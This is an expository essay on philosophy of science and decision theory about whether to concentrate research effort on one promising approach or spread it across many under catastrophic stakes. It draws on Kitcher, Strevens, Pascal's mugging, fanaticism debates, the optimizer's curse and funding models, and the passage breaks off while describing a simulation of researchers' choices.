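# One Promising Research Approach or Every Available One: Dividing Effort When the Stakes Are Catastrophic

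## What exactly is the choice?

Any group that takes on a hard problem has more ideas than it has people, money and time to pursue them, so it must decide how to divide its effort. An approach is a line of research aimed at solving a given problem. Concentration means putting most of the effort into one approach, and breadth means spreading it over many. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about an "economy of research" in the nineteenth century, because hypotheses are plentiful and testing even one takes time, energy and money. Economists and philosophers of science have since developed the idea in more detail. The stakes are the difference in value between solving the problem and failing to solve it, and the choice becomes uncomfortable when they are catastrophic.

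Suppose twelve researchers must solve a problem before a deadline to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can hire more. They know of six approaches. With unlimited staff, approach A's chance of success would approach 50%, while the chance for each of approaches B through F would approach 10%. On every approach, each extra researcher raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The twelve could all work on A, split up two to an approach, or choose something in between.

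The example is invented, but its structure comes from Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which introduced a mathematical version of this kind of problem to the philosophy of science. Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling that the chance approaches as more people join, and k measures how quickly it approaches that ceiling. The example fixes p for each method but leaves k open, and much depends on its value.

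### Chance, value and one more researcher

Expected value is an average in which each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. If she carries an umbrella, she stays dry but burdened, which she values at 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she gets either a soaking, which she values at 0, or a dry walk with nothing to carry, which she values at 10. The expected value of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella. If she instead valued the three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8, she would rank them in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected value of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. With three outcomes, the choice depends on how much better one is than another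 as well as on their order.

The twelve researchers don't have this problem because they face only two outcomes. If success is scored at 100 and failure at 0, a plan with a 48% chance of success has an expected value of 48, so the plan most likely to succeed also has the highest expected value. A third outcome, such as an experiment that itself sets off a disaster, would give them the same problem as the walker.

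The marginal return on an approach is how much one more unit of effort on it, here one researcher, raises the overall chance of success. If k is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, and nobody is working on anything else, the first researcher on A adds 13 percentage points, the second 9.6 and the third 7.1. The twelfth adds about half a point, bringing A to 48.6%. An approach can therefore be by far the best of the six and still be a poor choice for the next researcher.

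The chance that at least one of several approaches succeeds also depends on how their outcomes are related. Two approaches are independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the other's chance of success. In that case, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. With unlimited staff on A and B, this is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. This is less than the 60% you get by adding their chances of success, because that sum counts the cases where both succeed twice. With unlimited staff on all six, the chance of at least one success is about 70%.

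That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose B to F all rest on an assumption that A also needs, and succeed only in cases where A succeeds. Then the five extra approaches add nothing and the chance stays at 50%. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, the tendency of several approaches to fail together because they share an assumption or a weakness. Kitcher makes the opposite extreme assumption, that two methods never both succeed, to keep his algebra short. In the example, the chance that at least one approach works would then be the sum of the six ceilings, which is 100%. The twelve researchers have no such guarantee, so independence seems a more sensible starting assumption.

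### Four questions inside "try everything"

People who agree with the advice to "give up on the favourite and try everything" may be agreeing to quite different things.

Taking two researchers off A leaves ten people on it, which nobody would call abandoning A. Kitcher illustrates the difference with a fable about chemists who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry replaced it. Imagine that at noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier shifts the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides at once, which is a poor way to divide its effort. The actual change was more gradual, and a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to rescue phlogiston in the 1790s. Kitcher thinks this did chemistry no harm. He says the same of Alexander du Toit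 and the few geologists who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces it required were impossibly large. Du Toit's case is easier to like because drift turned out to be right. Nobody keeps a list of the stubborn minorities who were wrong and used up good people, so these stories support keeping a few researchers on an unpopular approach but don't show how many.

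The best choice for each researcher may not be the best choice for the group. If each of the twelve researchers picks the approach most likely to succeed with their help, and k is 0.3, they will all join A, because A with twelve people has a 48.6% chance of success and B with one person has a 2.6% chance. The group would do better if one of them moved to B. The twelfth researcher adds half a percentage point to the group's chance of success by working on A, but would add about 1.3 points as the first researcher on B, after discounting the cases in which A succeeds anyway.

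Kitcher suggests that baser motives might close this gap, and they can help, though not reliably. His point can be illustrated with researchers who care only about a prize, which everyone on the winning approach has an equal chance of collecting. If k is 1, each of the twelve people on A has a 4.2% chance of the prize (50% divided by twelve) and could get 6.3% by working on B alone, so somebody moves. If k is 0.3, the chance is 4.1% for staying and 2.6% for leaving, so nobody moves, although the group still needs someone to.

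Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue more generally, in *The Independence Thesis*, that good advice for a lone scientist can be bad advice for a scientific community, and vice versa. A scientist working alone would be foolish to stick to one theory whatever the evidence, but in a community this may keep a good idea alive long enough for others to test it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, distinguishes judging that a line of research deserves effort from telling a particular person to work on it. A philosopher can think climate research extremely worthwhile and still be the wrong person to do it. Similarly, some of the twelve may have skills that are useful only on A.

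The twelve must also decide whether to work on several approaches at once (parallel search) or try one and see how it goes before choosing the next (sequential search). In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, the economist Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development. He thought the case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best and could build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system. Sequential search lets a group learn from one approach before choosing the next. In the mathematical model of *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), effort that has not produced a solution counts as evidence against an approach, so the researcher should go to whichever approach has had the least effort so far. In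 our example, A starts well ahead of B, so the group could work on A without success for some time before B looked equally good.

But learning takes time. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, describe how physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. An informative failure is valuable in ordinary science, but it helps the twelve only if they have enough time left before the deadline to act on it.

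Finally, some research does harm. So far a failed approach has only used up the twelve's working hours, and on that assumption trying one more can seem nearly harmless. Fischer gives a simple formula in which the worth of pursuing a project equals its expected gain in knowledge minus its costs, by which he mostly means the effort of developing and testing ideas. The formula would have to be widened to include damage to bystanders. He also discusses a proposal by Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, who allow for outright prohibitions on pursuing questions with certain defects. One example is an experiment that makes laboratory animals suffer needlessly. Stronger reasons can override their prohibitions, which leaves open how strong those reasons have to be. If working on F could itself bring on the catastrophe, the twelve could no longer judge what F is worth to them from a 10% ceiling.

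### Working on an idea without believing it

Someone who joins approach B should expect to fail, since its chance of success never exceeds 10%. Is she acting against her own judgement?

Most philosophers who write about this would say that researchers can work on a theory without believing it. They rely on Larry Laudan's 1977 distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it because it may prove fruitful. Duerr and Fischer quote Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit, which includes stating an idea precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. It doesn't include believing the idea, or even thinking it probable. Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, points to the many nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it.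 Fischer's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which was well worth investigating even when much of the research still favoured stomach acid as the cause.

Researchers can also accept a result without pursuing it further. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, solved a long-standing problem and thereby ended a research programme, leaving mathematicians who accepted the result with little to pursue there.

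Without some distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, it is hard to see how a new theory could get started. A new theory has, almost by definition, been tested less than its established rival. If everyone works only on the theory with the best support, the new one never gets the work that might have earned it support. Pursuit is also easier to divide than belief. One person cannot comfortably accept two theories that contradict each other, but she can split her time between them. The twelve researchers can agree completely about the odds, rating A far above B, and still sensibly work on different approaches.

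Kitcher objects that a person who wants true beliefs for herself should also pursue the better-supported theory, because working out a doctrine that is probably false will probably produce more falsehood. Pursuing the inferior theory starts to look rational only when she thinks of herself as one member of a community. This worry seems fair for grand theories, where a clever defender can make a false idea look plausible for years. It applies less to the twelve researchers if they can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, as Kitcher assumes in his own model of competing methods. If B fails, the researcher working on it then has no solution rather than a false one. But Kitcher is right that her reason for working on B depends on what the other eleven are doing.

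### The case for each side

The best short argument for concentration is that extra researchers don't always add less than the ones before them, because much research needs a critical mass. Two people may be unable to run the experiment at all, and the tenth may add more than the first. Kitcher has a second curve for such cases, on which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose that every approach follows this curve and needs all twelve researchers to reach its ceiling. With two people on each approach, each gets to about 7% of its ceiling, so A has a 3.7% chance of success and the others have 0.7% each. Assuming independence, the overall chance of success is about 7%. With all twelve on A, it is 50%. On these assumptions, trying all six approaches leaves each with too few people to have much chance of working, and Kitcher's own result is that everyone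 should work on the best method.

Kitcher illustrates the case for breadth with a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everyone correctly judges that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they have still not found the structure because only model-building could have solved the problem. Breadth can have as large an advantage as concentration had earlier. In the model with diminishing returns, if k is 1, a single researcher achieves nearly two-thirds of what an approach can offer. Two people on each of the six independent approaches then have a 64% chance of at least one success, against 50% for all twelve on A.

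In practice, the 50% and the 10% would be somebody's estimates. Fischer reports Jamie Shaw's reading of studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, which is that reviewers can predict results to some degree for about five years ahead and hardly at all beyond that. If the deadline is twenty years off, the researchers should not put much trust in A's lead, which strengthens the case for breadth. They can trust the ranking more if the deadline is two years off. Fischer doubts that science divides as neatly as Shaw suggests into urgent work with a timetable and basic research without one, so this is only a rough guide.

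The 7% and the 64% come from the same twelve people, six ceilings and plan of two people per approach. Only the curve differs, and a research group facing a new problem will often not know which curve applies.

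## Do high stakes by themselves call for more approaches?

The percentages worked out for the twelve researchers did not depend on how bad failure would be. If the total effort is fixed and the only possible outcomes are success and catastrophe, the size of the stakes gives no reason to prefer breadth, even though leaving five approaches untried may seem irresponsible.

Suppose catastrophe is worth 0 and success is worth V, so that a higher V means higher stakes. A plan whose chance of success is P then has an expected value of V × P. Since V multiplies every plan's chance of success equally, raising it doesn't change which plan is best. When k was 1, breadth had a 64% chance of success and concentration had 50%, so their expected values are 64 and 50 if V is 100, and 640 million and 500 million if V is a billion. When each approach needed all twelve people, concentration had a 50% chance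 and breadth had about 7%, so concentration is better however large V is.

Larger stakes do make a mistake worse. Choosing the wrong plan when k is 1 loses 14 if V is 100 and 140 million if V is a billion. That is a good reason to find out which curve applies, if someone outside the group can do it. If the twelve have to find out themselves, their hours come out of the same fixed effort and the stakes cancel out again, so they should investigate only as far as doing so raises their chance of success.

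### Does caution favour breadth?

Expected value doesn't reflect people's attitudes to risk, and a cautious group might want to spread its effort as a cautious investor spreads her savings. But the twelve researchers face only two possible outcomes, whereas the investor could end up with many different sums, and spreading her savings makes the very low ones less likely.

With two outcomes, almost any sensible attitude to risk leads to the same choice. One plan stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, assumes that a dominating plan is always better, and points out that this is compatible with aversion to risk and with Allais preferences, in which people give extra weight to certainty. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that even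 critics of standard decision theory such as John Quiggin and Lara Buchak accept this assumption. The twelve face only two outcomes, success and catastrophe, so their plans can differ only in their chance of success. The plan most likely to succeed therefore dominates all the others, and the group should choose it however averse to risk they are.

An exception is maximin, the rule of judging each plan by its worst possible outcome. Every plan here could end in catastrophe, so a group that follows maximin would be indifferent between a 64% chance of success and a 7% chance. Maximin violates stochastic dominance, and even if a group accepts it, it gives no reason to pursue more approaches.

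Attitudes to risk can matter when success comes in degrees. Suppose a full solution is worth 100 and a partial one 50. Concentration has a 50% chance of producing the full solution and otherwise produces nothing, while breadth has a 10% chance of producing the full solution and a 70% chance of producing the partial one. Concentration has the higher expected value, 50 against 45, but neither plan dominates, because breadth is more likely to produce at least a partial solution. A group that cares more about the first 50 units of value than the second 50 could reasonably prefer breadth. For example, if it takes the square root of each value before averaging, breadth scores 5.95 and concentration scores 5.

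Even then, the size of the stakes need not matter. Multiplying every value by a thousand leaves both comparisons as they were. This is an instance of what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number should not change which gamble is better. People whose concern levels off towards a ceiling violate this principle. They value half of an enormous good almost as much as all of it, so larger stakes could lead them to choose breadth. Wilkinson thinks this is a mistake when the units are human lives, because one more life is worth the same however many there already are. Anyone who argues that larger stakes favour breadth, with effort fixed, would have to defend something like that ceiling.

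### How many approaches are worth paying for?

Unlike the twelve, a government or a large company can often hire more people. The stakes then matter because they affect how much total effort is worth paying for.

Suppose a funder can choose from a long list of independent approaches, each costing c and having the same chance p of success. It needs only one to work, and success is worth V. If it has funded n approaches, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The next approach helps only in that case, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of success. The funder should pay for it as long as V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ is at least c.

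If p is 0.1, c is 1 and V is 100, the 22nd approach is worth slightly more than it costs and the 23rd slightly less, so the funder should stop at 22. That gives a 90% chance of at least one success. If V is 1,000, the funder should stop at 44, which gives a 99% chance. Each tenfold rise in the stakes adds about 22 approaches, so the number grows with the logarithm of the stakes. If V is 1,000,000, the stakes are 10,000 times as high as in the first case, but the funder should pay for only five times as many approaches, 110.

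The chance of success per approach matters too, and in a less obvious way. With c still at 1, the rule gives these numbers:

| Chance of success per approach | Approaches worth funding if V = 100 | Approaches worth funding if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 3% | 37 | 112 |
| 1% | 1 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The funder needs more approaches as each becomes less likely to work, until the chance of success is so low that even the first is hardly worth its price. With higher stakes, that point comes at a lower chance of success, further down the table.

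The economist F. M. Scherer found much the same pattern with a more detailed model in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). He searched for the most profitable number of experiments when each costs $1,000, a success brings in a fixed sum every year until year 25, and future money is discounted at 6% a year. The best number rose steadily with the yearly benefit, and it was more sensitive to the benefit when each experiment was less likely to succeed. With a 1% chance per experiment and a benefit of $25,000 a year, a company running all its experiments in the first year should run 108, which gives it a 66% chance of at least one success. That stream of benefits is worth about $296,000 today, and the funding rule also gives 108 for these figures. Doubling the benefit raises the rule's number by only about 64%, to 177.

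Scherer concludes that a lower chance of success per approach calls for more approaches, but his results also show the floor in the table. At a 1% chance per experiment, no schedule he tried made a profit if the benefit was $7,500 a year or less. The best number of approaches also depends on their cost. In a separate simulation, he let the value of a success vary enormously, so that a few successes were worth far more than the rest and a second one could still be valuable. If an attempt cost $4,000 or less, profit was highest at 100 attempts, the most he allowed. When attempts cost so much that the company barely broke even, the best number was between 15 and 40.

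These numbers are correct only if the approaches succeed or fail independently, which Scherer warns may not be true when one organisation runs all the attempts and favours certain broad technical ideas. Suppose each approach still has a 10% chance of success, but all of them depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an independent 20% chance. The rule then supports 11 approaches instead of 22 when V is 100, and 21 instead of 44 when V is 1,000. However many are funded, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 50%. After the first 21, an unrelated approach with only a 1% chance of success would raise the overall chance by more than five times as much as a 22nd approach of the same kind. So a funder facing very high stakes should look for approaches that could work even if the shared assumption is false.

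### Does every far-fetched idea deserve a try?

The funding rule is awkward when the stakes are enormous, because "try everything" then seems to include ideas that almost nobody takes seriously. The first approach of any kind is worth funding when V × p is at least c, and a large enough V meets this condition however small p is.

Philosophers know a version of this problem as Pascal's mugging, a name the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. In his story, as the EA Forum describes it, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over five dollars. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that betting on God's existence is in our interest. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he claims to have magical powers and offers a reward instead. Pascal puts the chance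 that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, and thinks his wallet is worth one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and because he can find no flaw in the mathematics, he hands over the wallet.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, the uncomfortable view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets against malaria, which would certainly prevent one death, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people would buy the bednets. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small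 probabilities are poor, citing an experiment in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Another argument proceeds by small steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems good, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 trades he has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night. Beckstead and Thomas call taking all the trades reckless. To avoid this result, he must either refuse some trade however large the prize, which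 they call timidity, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. They regard none of the three options as comfortable.

A natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. The value of an extra good then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how well people lived in places and times that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that a donor might need to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. He adds that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up Scale Independence or accept a very sharp cut-off, at which no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

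Russell is not persuaded by the argument from distant places. It relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same faraway prospect to two options never changes which is better, and Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let lottery W create two happy lives if this happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can link the lotteries so that whenever X creates one life, Y creates one fewer than twice W's number, and vice versa. Together, X and Y then always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. Russell also shows that weaker versions of the principle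 can still support fanaticism, and he leaves the question open.

Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton argues that each of us lives only once, and so will never make enough long-shot gambles for them to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people gamble in moral matters, so the long shots average out across the group. This reply seems weaker when everyone faces the same catastrophe, because if it happens there may be no later gambles to make up for it.

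A research group can avoid part of this dispute. Fanaticism is a claim about prizes of any size, but a real problem has stakes of a particular size, so some probabilities of success are always too small to justify funding. That threshold can be very low. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and $2,000 spent elsewhere would save one life for certain, a $2 million project is a better use of the money if it raises the chance of preventing the catastrophe by more than one in eight million. The case for the project then depends on telling a one in eight million chance from a one in eight billion chance, which nobody can do reliably.

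### The best-looking idea is probably overrated

Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* why the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint when estimates are uncertain. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be highest partly because it errs upward. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth nothing and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With a thousand such options, it would average about 3.2.

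The expected disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected of similar options beforehand. In the simplest case, if true values vary about as much as the errors do, the estimate should move halfway to that expectation. If the errors are three times as large as the variation in true values, it should move nine-tenths of the way. Estimates for far-fetched ideas are usually the least reliable, so they should move the most. If a funder picks the most exciting of a thousand wild proposals and multiplies its estimated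 chance of success by eight billion lives, the result will mostly reflect error in the estimate.

Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend similarly advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. This kind of correction cannot rule out every long shot, because an estimate moved most of the way to zero is still above zero, and a large enough V can make up for the reduction. The curse also applies to the favourite, Approach A. Its 50% is the highest of six estimates, so it is probably somewhat too high, which slightly weakens the case for concentration.

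### What else could the money do?

Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same effort, is a better reason to turn down most far-fetched ideas. Suppose the $2 million project has a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe. It would save 8,000 lives on average, compared with the 1,000 that the money would save elsewhere. But suppose that spending the same $2 million on an ordinary approach to the same problem would raise the chance of success by one in 10,000, which would save 800,000 lives on average. The far-fetched project is then a hundred times worse than the ordinary one, whatever the stakes, because both projects aim at the same V, which cancels out of the comparison as before. Far-fetched ideas are worth pursuing only when the better ones have run out, or have absorbed so much effort that more would add almost nothing.

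Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal should also consider what might happen if he keeps his wallet. Some other being might reward him for refusing, and he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The two possibilities cancel out, and the mugger's offer looked attractive only because Pascal hadn't considered the alternative. In the same way, a funder who hears one wild proposal should also consider the equally wild ones that nobody has pitched.

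Hiller and Hasan don't want to ignore all small probabilities. One more car journey has only a slight chance of making climate change worse, but it is more likely to do harm than good, so the chance still counts. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) uses this by replacing the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances of affecting it. A small chance that a research idea will help also counts if there is even a little evidence for it, since no equally likely opposite outcome cancels it out. A funder would then have to compare the idea with other uses of the money, and expected value would favour trying it if the funder had money left after paying for everything better.

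## How should a fixed amount of effort be divided?

A funder can keep adding approaches until the next one costs more than it is worth, but the twelve researchers can put someone on B only by taking her off something else. They therefore have to compare marginal returns. If one more person on B would raise the overall chance of success by more than the last person on A does, someone should move from A to B. As long as each extra person adds less than the one before, the division is best when no such move would help.

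### The favourite deserves a lead

Kitcher solves this problem for two methods that cannot both succeed. Their ceilings are p₁ and p₂, k is the same for both, and n of the N available people work on the better method. One more person adds about kp₁e^(−kn) to the better method's chance of success, or about kp₂e^(−k(N−n)) to the other's. Setting these two gains equal and taking logarithms gives n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

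Rearranging this shows that the better method should have (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k more people than the other. This difference doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for a workforce of twenty or two hundred. If the whole workforce is smaller than this difference, everyone should work on the better method.

The twelve researchers have six approaches, which succeed or fail independently, so more than one can succeed. Let k be 0.25, so that an approach with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−n/4)), where p, the maximum chance of success, is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. One person achieves 22% of an approach's maximum, four achieve 63% and twelve achieve 95%. How many more people A should get than B depends on the odds at each approach's maximum, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 9 for B. A's odds are nine times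 as good, so it should get ln 9 ÷ 0.25, or about nine, more people than B.

The first nine researchers should therefore join A. The next five should each start a different approach, and the fifteenth should join A. With twelve people, nine would work on A and one on each of three others.

| Researchers | Division | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | All on A | 47.5% |
| 12 | Nine on A, one on each of three others | 48.3% |
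| 12 | Two on each approach | 34.3% |
| 48 | All on A | 50.0% |
| 48 | Eight on each approach | 63.9% |
| 48 | Fifteen on A, six or seven on each of the others | 66.4% |

With twelve people, the best division beats putting everyone on A by less than one percentage point, while an even split does 13 points worse. So a small group should keep most of its people on the promising approach, and loses little by keeping all of them there. With 48 people, adding more to A helps very little, and A can't get past 50% however many join it. In the best division, A still has about nine more people than each of the other approaches, but its share is now less than a third of the workforce.

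These divisions rely on the estimate of A's ceiling, which is probably too high if A was picked for having the highest estimate. Suppose the true ceiling is 30%. A's lead should then be about five, and the best division of twelve people is seven on A and one on each of the others, which gives a 32.7% chance. If the group trusts the 50% estimate and puts nine on A and three elsewhere, the chance is 31.6%. Overestimating A's ceiling by that much lowers the chance by about one percentage point, so the group shouldn't spend much time arguing over the exact figure.

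### Teams can be too small

Under the formula used so far, even one person working alone on B has some chance of success. Suppose instead that an approach has no chance with fewer than four people and follows the same formula with four or more.

Putting two people on each approach now gives no chance of success. Nine on A and one on each of three others gives a 44.7% chance, all of it from A, because the three people working alone contribute nothing. Eight on A and four on B gives 46.8%, and three teams of four gives 40%. The best plan is to put all twelve on A, which gives 47.5%. If the group doesn't know whether there is a minimum, nine on A is a fairly safe choice, because if there is one, this plan loses only a few percentage points, while two on each approach would have no chance.

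A minimum team size can also reverse the result for 48 people. If every approach needs at least ten people, putting eight on each has no chance of success, while putting all 48 on A has a 50% chance. Putting eighteen on A and ten on each of three others does better than either, with a 62.1% chance. The minimum limits how many approaches the group can staff properly, but it rules out working on more than one only when the group is too small for a second team or would lose too much by taking people off the first.

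Kitcher's second curve leads to similar conclusions without a sharp minimum. On that curve, a method reaches its ceiling with kN people. If k is below ½, the community can and should staff both methods fully. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the better one. Between these values, the last people to join a nearly complete team add almost nothing, so it can be better to leave both teams incomplete. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) make the same exception in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, arguing that society usually gains from parallel projects unless the returns to a larger team outweigh the benefits of variety.

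Teams can also be too large. Stephen Stich gave Kitcher the example of a method that depends on observing sensitive organisms, whose behaviour would change if too many scientists crowded into the field. In such a case, the group should move people off A sooner than the formula implies.

### Approaches that fail together

Trying several approaches helps only if some can succeed where others fail. If five approaches each have a 30% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%.

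Now suppose all five approaches rest on a single assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true, and each approach succeeds 75% of the time when it is true. Each still has a 30% chance of success, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. But all five fail in the 60% of cases where the assumption is false, so the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 40%.

A reviewer who judged the five proposals separately would give each 30% in both cases, and could easily fund all five without noticing the difference. To find it, someone has to look at the proposals together and ask what would make them all fail.

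When all five approaches share the assumption, the first gives a 30% chance of success, the second raises it to 37.5%, and the third to 39.4%. The fourth and fifth together add only 0.6 percentage points. Replacing one of the five with an independent approach that also has a 30% chance raises the total from 40% to 58%, and replacing two raises it to 70%. So if B and C share A's main assumption and D, E and F don't, the three researchers who are not on A should work on D, E and F.

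Breadth is also favoured when the failure of one approach makes the others more likely to succeed. This can happen in basic research, where Dasgupta and Maskin point out that there is sometimes only one right way of solving a problem and nobody knows in advance which it is. If exactly one of five approaches is right and each has enough people to reach its ceiling, trying all five is certain to work.

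### Will researchers divide themselves this way?

No one is in charge of most scientific communities, so a good division of effort has to come from individual choices. Kitcher worries that scientists who each follow the evidence will all choose the same method. He extends this worry to theories with a second model, in which one of two rival theories is true and the community can either back the more likely one or divide itself between them.

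Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two theories are true, with q₁ slightly higher. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community instead divides, and is large enough to give both theories a proper chance, researchers solve the true theory's current problems with probability p. Settling the dispute is then worth u₂, which is less than u₁ because some of the effort went into the false theory. If the dispute remains unsettled, the community gains nothing. Dividing the community is better whenever p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

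In the phlogiston fable, q₁ and q₂ were 0.51 and 0.49. Even if p is only 10% and u₂ is half of u₁, dividing the chemists is the better plan, because 0.05 is greater than 0.02. If q₁ and q₂ are instead 0.6 and 0.4, dividing them is the worse plan, because 0.05 is less than 0.2. Each chemist ought to believe the same thing in both cases, so the community cannot decide how to divide its effort from belief alone. However, this model assumes that backing the wrong theory does as much harm as backing the right one does good, which seems too pessimistic about the by-products of failed research.

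Rewards might divide researchers better than belief does. Suppose again that researchers care only about a prize, which everyone on the winning approach has an equal chance of collecting. All twelve will then stay on A, since nobody has a reason to leave until A has 23 people, but even the best division would raise their chance of success by less than a percentage point. With 48 researchers, the competition can settle at 31 on A and three or four on each of the others, which gives a 62.7% chance of at least one success. This is about three-quarters of the way from the 50% they would get by all working on A to the best possible 66.4%.

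The prize works less well when an approach needs a team of some minimum size, because one person who leaves approach A achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move her whole team when she changes her mind. He thinks some local autocracy can make a community more flexible.

Strevens (*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, 2003) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why science follows the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats the rule as a way of allocating researchers and argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little for society. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success.

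Under Marge, 13 of the 48 researchers would work on A and seven on each of the others, which is slightly too few on A. Marge fully rewards someone on B for raising B's chance of success, although A would also succeed in about half the cases where B does. The priority rule gives no reward for coming second, so B becomes less attractive and more people choose A. Strevens argues that the result is close to the best division. But the prize in the previous example, which also rewards only success, put 31 people on A when 15 would have been best. How closely a reward for success matches the community's needs therefore depends on how it is shared within a team.

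Dasgupta and Maskin reach a less favourable conclusion about prizes. In their model, two research units each choose a project. Similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. They prove that, under certain conditions, competition for a winner-takes-all reward leads the units to choose projects that are too similar.

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize. Each has a 40% chance of success, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to win. If they run the same experiment and always succeed or fail together, society has a 40% chance of a solution and each laboratory has a 20% chance of the prize. If one switches to an independent experiment, society's chance rises to 64% and each laboratory's rises to 32%. The laboratory that switches gets only half of the benefit, and its rival gets the other half without switching. If switching costs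 more than 12% of the prize but less than 24%, the laboratory won't switch, although society would gain if it did. A prize can therefore draw researchers away from a crowded approach and still leave too many of them relying on approaches with the same weaknesses.

### What if they can't see what the others are doing?

Kitcher and Strevens both assume that every scientist knows how many people work on each project and how each project responds to extra effort. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg tested these assumptions with a simulation. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a 35-by-35 square whose opposite edges were joined. The scientists chose between two projects with the same ceiling, one of which needed more people to reach it. They were rewarded under the Marge scheme and could see only colleagues within a certain distance.

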